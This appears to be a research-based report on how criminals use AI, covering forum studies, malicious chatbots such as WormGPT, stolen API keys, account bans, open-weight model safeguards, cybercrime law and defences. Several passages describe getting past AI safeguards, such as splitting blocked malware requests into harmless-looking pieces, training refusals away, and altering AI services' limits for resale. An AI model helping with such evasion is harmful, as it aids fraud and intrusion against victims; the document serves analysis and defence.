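Much of the material found by searching crime forums can be irrelevant. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) searched a commercial archive of these forums for discussions of AI and its malicious uses. The search returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163 after reading a summary of each thread. They deliberately excluded some threads, including those about pornographic images and cryptocurrency investment schemes, but a simple keyword count would have included nearly all the discarded threads.

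Some of the posts don't come from criminals. Dupont and colleagues point out that police and security analysts join these forums under false identities and have to post regularly to stay credible. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to generate posts to improve their reputations, which annoyed other members. Sophos found that a forum administrator's advertisement for a tool that hides malware was worded almost identically to something someone else had posted on X the day before.

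A fall in mentions is just as hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined steadily. They think people may have stopped asking for advice because the method worked.

### What people on the open forums say

Hughes and colleagues make the most detailed case that AI has so far had a limited effect on cybercrime. They used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive, which holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. Two researchers read about 3,200 of the 97,895 threads in the study. Of these, 300 came from a random sample, 300 came from a sample spread across topics, and the rest were threads about AI-assisted coding that a language model had selected. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

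Using several samples was important because the threads the language model chose, though longer and more interesting, left out some of the most common uses of AI. On their own, they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture.

The researchers found plenty of interest in malicious services, which they call "Dark AI", but little evidence that they helped anyone. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats in which a bot had discussed something illegal. Those who tried to get working code often reported that it needed a lot of expert help. WormGPT never came up in more than about 25 threads at a time. Discussion of such products had been declining since early 2024, which seems to conflict with KELA's finding that mentions tripled that year. KELA counted "tactics" as well as tools and may have watched different forums, but without its data it is unclear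 which finding is more accurate.

According to the study, beginners gained little from AI because the underground economy already supplied much of what they needed. They can rent a service that knocks a website offline or find a ready-made malware script. A beginner who asks a chatbot to write the script has to notice its mistakes and get them fixed, which takes skill that beginners lack. One forum member warned that without some grasp of programming "you won't know what part of the code broke". Beginners also come to forums for company and a sense of belonging, which chatbots don't provide well.

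People who could already program found AI useful, mainly for routine coding they would otherwise have pieced together from web searches. They mostly described using it in their day jobs and hobbies.

AI had made more difference to schemes that earn very little per victim or per click and so depend on volume. Forum members used it to fill spam websites with text, run fake social media accounts and keep up conversations in romance scams. Much of the work was still manual even in these schemes. Some scammers complained that AI was hurting business because lonely people could now talk to a chatbot instead and those who still looked for a person had become more suspicious.

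Hughes and colleagues read another 575 threads from later data, which run to July 2026, and found that Claude had become a common programming tool on the forums, much as it had in the software industry. The gains still went mainly to people with experience. Members repeatedly announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. Some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. The researchers suggest that AI's largest effect on crime may eventually come from putting honest programmers out of work and pushing some of them into fraud.

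### Doubts on the more exclusive forums

Forums that anyone can join may attract less capable criminals. Dupont and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using data from the security company Flare, which also monitors forums that vet their members. The 163 conversations took place on 21 forums between January and July 2025 and involved 1,661 people. The researchers rated about 32% of the conversations as showing high technical expertise and 40% as showing low expertise.

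These criminals discussed malicious products almost as often as legal ones, in 50 threads compared with 61. But 21 of the 27 malicious products came up only once or twice. The most discussed, WormGPT, appeared in 13 threads, compared with 32 for ChatGPT.

Much of the discussion was about whether the products were any good. When someone asked where to find DarkGPT, another member replied that it sounded like marketing "to attract newbies". Others dismissed FraudGPT and the current WormGPT as scams. Some worried that a seller could hide a backdoor in a tool and take whatever its users stole. Members also had doubts about mainstream models, mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic can see what people type and may pass it to the police.

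Concerns made up 17.6% of the passages the researchers coded, and half of those were doubts about whether AI was as useful as people claimed. One experienced member thought AI had lowered the barrier "a little bit" for scripts and phishing emails but that good malware still took advanced knowledge, though he wondered whether he was just trying to protect his job. A French-speaking member was more alarmed by what a beginner could do with such tools.

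The researchers found inventive uses, especially in fraud. People discussed chatbots that would rehearse a scam call with them, and software that would suggest arguments to a caller while the victim was still on the line. Technical uses such as malware development seemed harder to get right. Dupont and colleagues conclude that in early 2025 criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", and that only a small core had real expertise.

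### How much the forum studies can show

Neither study's data covers activity in private groups or state hacking units. Both teams also acknowledge that criminals on forums have good reason to keep quiet about profitable uses of AI.

Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had changed hacking, other people would by now be selling tools, guides and services based on it. This is a good argument about malicious services, because their sellers have to advertise and a thriving trade would be hard to hide. It is much weaker for criminals who use Claude or a downloaded model, since they may not need to buy anything from other criminals. When forum members asked for AI-driven bots, the researchers saw them being sent to mainstream companies' products. The two studies are therefore fairly strong evidence that branded malicious services have had little effect, but weaker evidence about AI as a whole.

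The age of the data also matters, because Dupont and colleagues stopped collecting in July 2025, when AI agents were less capable than they are now. The Cambridge study covers later months, which partly addresses this problem, but the Cambridge researchers read far fewer of the 2026 threads. Their conclusion that there is no evidence of "major structural disruption" to hacking also counts only very large changes. The attacker who used OpenClaw and Claude Code to break into more than 900 websites, for example, could do so without changing how the rest of the criminal economy works.

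KELA and Halcyon sell protection against the threats they describe, and SOCRadar's article on WormGPT ends by promoting the company's own AI product. Dupont and colleagues give an example of exaggeration from 2025, when a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed that AI played a part in 80% of ransomware. Experienced security professionals then exposed its flaws.

But a financial interest does not determine which way a company's findings will lean. Rapid7 and ReliaQuest also sell security services, and both play down the branded products. Sophos found that only a limited number of criminals had made generative AI part of their social engineering. Dupont's co-author Paquette works for Flare, which would presumably benefit if the paper were more alarming. Hughes and colleagues have no product to sell, but they openly criticize the AI industry's claims and their main advice is "don't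 panic", so their views may also have influenced their findings.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies can see how people use their models, which forum researchers can't. Their reports describe more serious attacks than most of those on the forums. Google has described Russian state hackers using malware that queries a model, and attackers who automated the exploitation of newly fixed flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its models for espionage. According to Hughes and colleagues, the group mainly used the AI to automate common open-source hacking tools so that it could work on a larger scale. Outside researchers questioned Anthropic's claim that the attack was 90% autonomous, and Dupont and colleagues note that the model's hallucinations made the attack less effective.

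None of these attackers needed a product like WormGPT, which supports the forum studies. But the reports also suggest that AI has a larger overall effect than is visible on the forums.

AI companies know only about the misuse they detect on their own systems. They also have an interest in reporting foiled attacks, because doing so makes them look vigilant and their models look powerful. Their reports describe individual cases, which show what some attackers can do but not what share of attacks involve AI.

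The two sides come closest to agreeing about fraud. Both forum studies found that criminals were adopting AI faster for scams than for hacking. Dupont and colleagues also cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that AI makes online scams considerably larger and more profitable. They caution that this could reflect either a broad change or the success of a few early adopters. Even a broad change need not involve malicious services, because a mainstream chatbot will help with most of the writing in a romance scam without detecting the scam.

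## What can be done against malicious models?

AI companies have cut many criminals off from their models, but some of these criminals have regained access by other means. Most of the malicious chatbots that researchers reported to platforms have stayed online, and none of the published investigations of these products mentions a criminal charge against a seller. Organisations therefore have to rely mainly on their own protections. Login and payment checks are among the best, because they work equally well whether a person or a model wrote a fraudulent email.

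### Banning the accounts

Google limits misuse of Gemini by building protections into the model, running classifiers (separate programs that flag suspicious requests or answers) and closing accounts. Closing accounts matters most against wrappers, because a wrapper with hundreds of customers may depend on just a few accounts with its supplier.

Xanthorox is the only branded service whose supplier has publicly confirmed cutting it off, but it was apparently still on sale four months after Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the ban.

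The total number of banned accounts is a poor measure of crime. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that figure covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The company gives no separate figure for criminals.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used both ChatGPT accounts and OpenAI's API. Advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human fraudsters using ChatGPT later took over the conversation. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. OpenAI banned the accounts and the API customer. It thinks the gang was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it had to rely mostly on what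 the fraudsters had typed.

OpenAI does not report whether that gang moved to another model, but it has evidence that a different operation continued after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. This was a state operation with hundreds of staff, whereas a small-time fraudster might have given up. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the people the company bans increasingly seem to use several models.

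Investigators can also use information that isn't available to a filter. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that some Russian-language users asked for help with separate pieces of code after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests for malware. Each piece may look harmless on its own. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the company connected these users to criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

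### When the account belongs to someone else

Bans work less well against attackers who use stolen AI keys, because their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks by suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took AI keys from the companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another attacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The keys came from Anthropic's customers, not from its own systems, so the company can't prevent such thefts alone. It advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their main systems.

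Resellers make access easier to buy. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at the login company Okta found advertisements for more than half a dozen illicit services. One, Poison Claude, claimed to keep its prices low by using the free credit a cloud company gives new customers. If that is true, the operator may replace any closed accounts with new ones to get more free credit, so the cloud company would do better to check new customers more carefully.

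Some resellers also steal from their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but passed the requests to a different model, and used its software to steal the customers' Anthropic logins. The group then sold those logins to other resellers.

Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case in which someone used a model's answers to train another model without permission. It says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. The company can only report misuse that it detects, but its finding fits complaints from forum users that Fable 5's restrictions were too hard to bypass.

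A company can also sue, as Microsoft did in December 2024 when it filed a civil case in Virginia against ten unidentified people in a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network found customers' login details exposed online, used them to enter AI services and altered what those services would do. They then resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The business resembles a malicious service in that separate groups built, sold and used the tools, although the case does not involve phishing or malware.

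The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members began to speculate about who would be named, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Others published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations.

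Microsoft calls the reaction evidence of a "powerful deterrent". The reaction is good evidence that the members were frightened, but Microsoft gives no figures on whether the abuse declined. A civil court can't imprison anyone, and it may struggle to enforce an order against someone in Iran. The seizure and the loss of anonymity may therefore matter more than any eventual judgment.

### Removing chatbots and models

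Platforms that host chatbots have an easier job than AI companies because the chatbots are public. Yet months after Lin and colleagues reported malicious chatbots, 69.6% of those on Poe and 86.3% of those on FlowGPT were still available.

Poe asked the researchers for the chatbots' names, while FlowGPT never replied. A difference this large between the two platforms' removal rates would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred, so Poe may have acted on some of the names. But the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports led to any removals, and the chatbots' creators may have deleted some themselves. Even if Poe was responsible for every removal, it left more than two thirds of the chatbots in place.

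Lin and colleagues suggest that companies should also close the sellers' shops. The sellers of XXXGPT, WormGPT and FraudGPT took cryptocurrency through Sellix or BTCPay Server, and BlackHatGPT's seller had a shop on Netlify, an ordinary web-hosting company. Sellix and Netlify can close a customer's page, but BTCPay Server is free software that sellers can run themselves, so they could set it up again elsewhere.

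Removing models is harder because copies spread. In their later study, Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the uncensored models they had found on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them, or 33%. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope 1,670, with some models on more than one platform. Deleting a model from Hugging Face would not remove these copies, or any that people have already downloaded.

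At the time of the study, Hugging Face's moderators relied on users to report models. Lin and colleagues want platforms to look for uncensored models themselves. After hearing of the findings, OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services. OpenCSG's promise could matter a great deal because it hosted almost two thirds of the models that had spread, while WiseModel hosted only one.

If platforms removed everything in the researchers' count, they would delete ordinary base models along with tools built for crime. The same study examined 229 programs on GitHub that used uncensored models and classed only 14 as malicious, all of them for role-play or storytelling. The 10a Labs review classed a quarter of similar programs as malicious. Platforms could reasonably start with models whose makers advertise fraud or malware, though those makers would probably then change their descriptions.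 Removal might still put off beginners, who are the main customers for malicious services and may not know where else to look.

### What developers can do before releasing a model

Any protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights at release. There are two main ways to provide it, and a third measure is to test how much harm a determined attacker could do despite it.

One defense is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues had some success filtering out material relevant to biological weapons, but OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this reduction that performed about equally well on general tests. With refusals trained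 away, the two models also did about equally well on biology.

The two results are compatible, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the dangerous material, whereas half of a large collection may still contain most of the facts at least once. Wallace and colleagues see a possible advantage in their result, since an attacker who trained gpt-oss on the missing text might gain little.

Filtering training data is a poor defense against phishing. A developer can identify papers about dangerous biological viruses, but a fake invoice uses the same language as a real one, and a model trained without payment requests would be of little use to a business. Code is similarly hard to filter because programs that encrypt files or log in to other computers have many legitimate uses.

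The second approach, training against tampering, prepares a model for an attacker who will fine-tune it. The developer simulates such an attack during training, checks how harmful the result is and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, if *θ* stands for the model's weights and *A*(*θ*) for the weights after the simulated attack, the training tries to minimise

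*L*(ordinary tasks, *θ*) − *λ* × *L*(harmful tasks, *A*(*θ*))

*L* is the penalty for poor answers, and *λ* sets the priority the developer gives to resisting the attack. The minus sign rewards weights that remain bad at harmful tasks even after someone tries to improve their performance.

The method can prepare a model only for the kinds of attack its developers simulate, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the protection has been weak so far. For phishing, the two parts of the formula also conflict, because the harmful task and the ordinary one are both to write a persuasive business email. Making the model worse at one will probably make it worse at the other.

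### Testing a maliciously fine-tuned copy

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested whether the version they release refuses harmful requests. These tests give little evidence of what an attacker could do after altering the model. Wallace and colleagues trained their malicious copies of gpt-oss to measure this. They kept the copies private and published only an outline of the method.

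For biology, they trained a copy to browse the web and answer questions about laboratory work. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that players solve by breaking into a practice system. They trained on the easier challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test, along with five simulated networks where the model had to carry out a multi-step attack.

The biology copy scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

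The comparison with DeepSeek probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, because the researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training. Overstating the added danger is a fairly safe mistake. The comparison also influenced the decision to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

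OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither malicious copy had reached the level the company calls "High", at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. This threshold is far above ordinary cybercrime. A model well below it could still write excellent phishing emails in many languages, so the result doesn't show that the risk of fraud is low.

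The test also measures what attackers could do with the methods of August 2025, but the weights will still be available when better methods exist. If each developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

### The argument for open weights

Some critics of open weights want restricted access as well as better tests. In a 2024 study, Lin and colleagues recommend giving access to uncensored models mainly to vetted organisations and specific research projects. In practice this would end free downloads, since nobody can vet the people who copy a public file.

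Supporters of open weights reply that many people benefit from them. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Security testers can get help that a commercial model refuses to give, and no supplier can suddenly withdraw the model. Open weights also let outsiders study how models work. Much of the evidence on how easily refusals can be removed, and on how training on a narrow task can make a model hostile, comes from experiments on open-weight models.

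Supporters of open-weight models can point out that most malicious services whose underlying model is known used commercial models, so keeping weights secret did not prevent them. But the known cases probably understate the use of open-weight models. As AI companies get better at banning criminals, criminals will have more reason to download a model instead.

Whether developers should withhold a model depends partly on the crime it could be used for. Models that can write a convincing fraudulent email are already on many private computers, so withholding the next one would do little to reduce phishing. But the best open-weight models are still improving quickly, and a more capable one could let attackers hack in ways that today's models can't. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to test models for hacking ability, and to delay or withhold any that perform too well.

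### Laws against tools for computer crime

Selling a tool for crime can itself be a crime. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires members to outlaw making, selling or distributing a device, including a computer program, that is "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems. The person must also intend the device to be used for one of these offences. Members may opt out of much of the article. Russia, where several of the forums that advertise malicious models are based or find their users, has not joined the treaty.

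Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires countries to outlaw supplying tools for certain offences, but fraud is not on its list. A chatbot adapted to write ransomware could fall under it, while one that only writes false invoices probably would not. Countries can fill this gap with their own laws. In the United Kingdom, section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply an article for use in fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

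In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 corresponds to Article 6. It covers anyone who makes, supplies or offers to supply an article intending that someone will use it for an offence such as unauthorised access. It also covers a supplier who believes that such use is likely, which is easier to prove than intent. The maximum sentence is two years. Buyers also commit an offence if they obtain the article to use it for such a crime.

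An "article" includes a program or data in electronic form, so a downloadable tool like KawaiiGPT would count. A subscription is less clear because the customer receives only the model's answers. A prosecutor could argue that malicious code in an answer is an article, or charge the seller with assisting the customer's crime.

Proof of the seller's state of mind matters because the same tool can be lawful or criminal. Article 6 does not apply to authorised testing or to the protection of a computer system. Without this exception, the makers of ordinary penetration-testing software would be at risk of prosecution. Prosecutors in England and Wales must consider, among other things, whether a tool is widely used for lawful purposes and sold through legitimate channels.

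Some sellers have made prosecution easier by stating a criminal purpose. The seller of the original WormGPT openly advertised help with illegal activity, which is hard to read as an offer to security testers. The purpose is less clear when a seller describes a product as a penetration-testing assistant, as KawaiiGPT's web page does. A prosecutor would then need other evidence, such as private messages to customers or the forums where the seller advertised.

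### Prosecutions so far

Sellers of malicious software can be convicted even if they market it as a security tool. In 2018 a US court sentenced the maker of LuminosityLink, a program for controlling other people's computers, to 30 months in prison. He had sold it for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers as a tool for system administrators. But he admitted knowing that some customers used it to break into computers, and he had helped them do so on HackForums, where WormGPT later went on sale.

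Courts have also punished people who supply phishing tools. In April 2025 a court in Manchester sentenced the creator of LabHost, a subscription service that provided fake websites of banks and other companies, to eight and a half years in prison. The charges included supplying articles for use in fraud. Like users of a malicious chatbot, LabHost's customers paid a monthly fee for something they could not easily make themselves.

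At least one person has been convicted of making malware with the help of generative AI. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year sentence. He had used mainstream AI tools and was not selling criminal ones.

There are no known cases against sellers of malicious chatbots, perhaps partly because many sellers are anonymous or live in countries that won't extradite them. With incomes as small as WormGPT's, they may also seem less urgent to pursue than ransomware gangs.

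It is also hard to connect a service to a victim. Lin and colleagues compared phishing content from the nine services they studied with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages, and found no close match. They also found no record that anyone had submitted the services' malware to VirusTotal. This does not rule out that people used the services, because a model may write something different each time and the sample of real emails was tiny. A charge of supplying an illegal tool may not require proof that anyone used it, but police are more likely to investigate when there are victims.

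### Defences that don't depend on who wrote the attack

The best protection against phishing for passwords is a login that a fake website can't capture. Victims can type a password, or a code from a text message, into any page, and the criminal can then use it on the real site. With a passkey or hardware security key, the user's device holds a secret key for each website and never sends it. To log in, the device uses the key to sign a random message from the site, but only for the web address where the user registered. A fake site therefore gets nothing useful, however persuasive the email that led the victim there.

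Some attacks can get around passkeys. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI throughout its operations and got in mainly by abusing the legitimate process for signing in to a new device. In this kind of attack, the victim approves the attacker's device on the real website, so a passkey may not help. Companies can turn this process off for staff who don't need it. Malware can also steal the small file that keeps a user logged in, and many services still let people log in with a password instead.

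A passkey doesn't protect against a false invoice, because the victim sends the money willingly. Companies can prevent this fraud by checking any new bank details with a call to the supplier on a number already on file, never one from the email, and by having a second person approve large payments. Both checks take time, and an employee who thinks the managing director is waiting may be tempted to skip them, so they work best when nobody, including the managing director, can waive them.

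Heiding and colleagues' model of phishing profits gives a rough idea of how effective these defences need to be. With the same click rates, costs and payments as before, a campaign stops making money when the following share of its payments fails.

| Email | Share of payments that defences must stop |
|---|---|
| Generic | 92% |
| Personalised by a model | 87% |
| Personalised by a person | 16% |

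Fairly modest defences would therefore make it unprofitable for a person to write to each target, at least when the average payment is $136. A model's emails cost so little that they would still be profitable. Better defences save victims money in every case, but defenders should not expect AI phishing to disappear just because most attempts fail.

Recognizing known files is becoming less useful against malware. The same espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it if it was detected. Software that monitors for suspicious behavior doesn't depend on the file being already known. Installing security updates quickly also helps, since attackers have begun to automate attacks on flaws that already have a fix.

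Backups can let a company recover from ransomware without paying. But the attacker who targeted European political organisations had tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. Companies therefore need to keep copies where intruders can't reach them, and should test them before an emergency. Backups don't help when the attacker threatens to publish stolen data, as ShinyHunters does. In one ShinyHunters attack, the intruders went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A company can limit such damage by giving each account access only to what it needs.

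People can get some help spotting scams from the same chatbots that criminals use. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. The company can't count the scams it fails to notice, so the true ratio may be lower. But asking a chatbot about a suspicious message is free, and it gives the recipient a reason to pause before replying.
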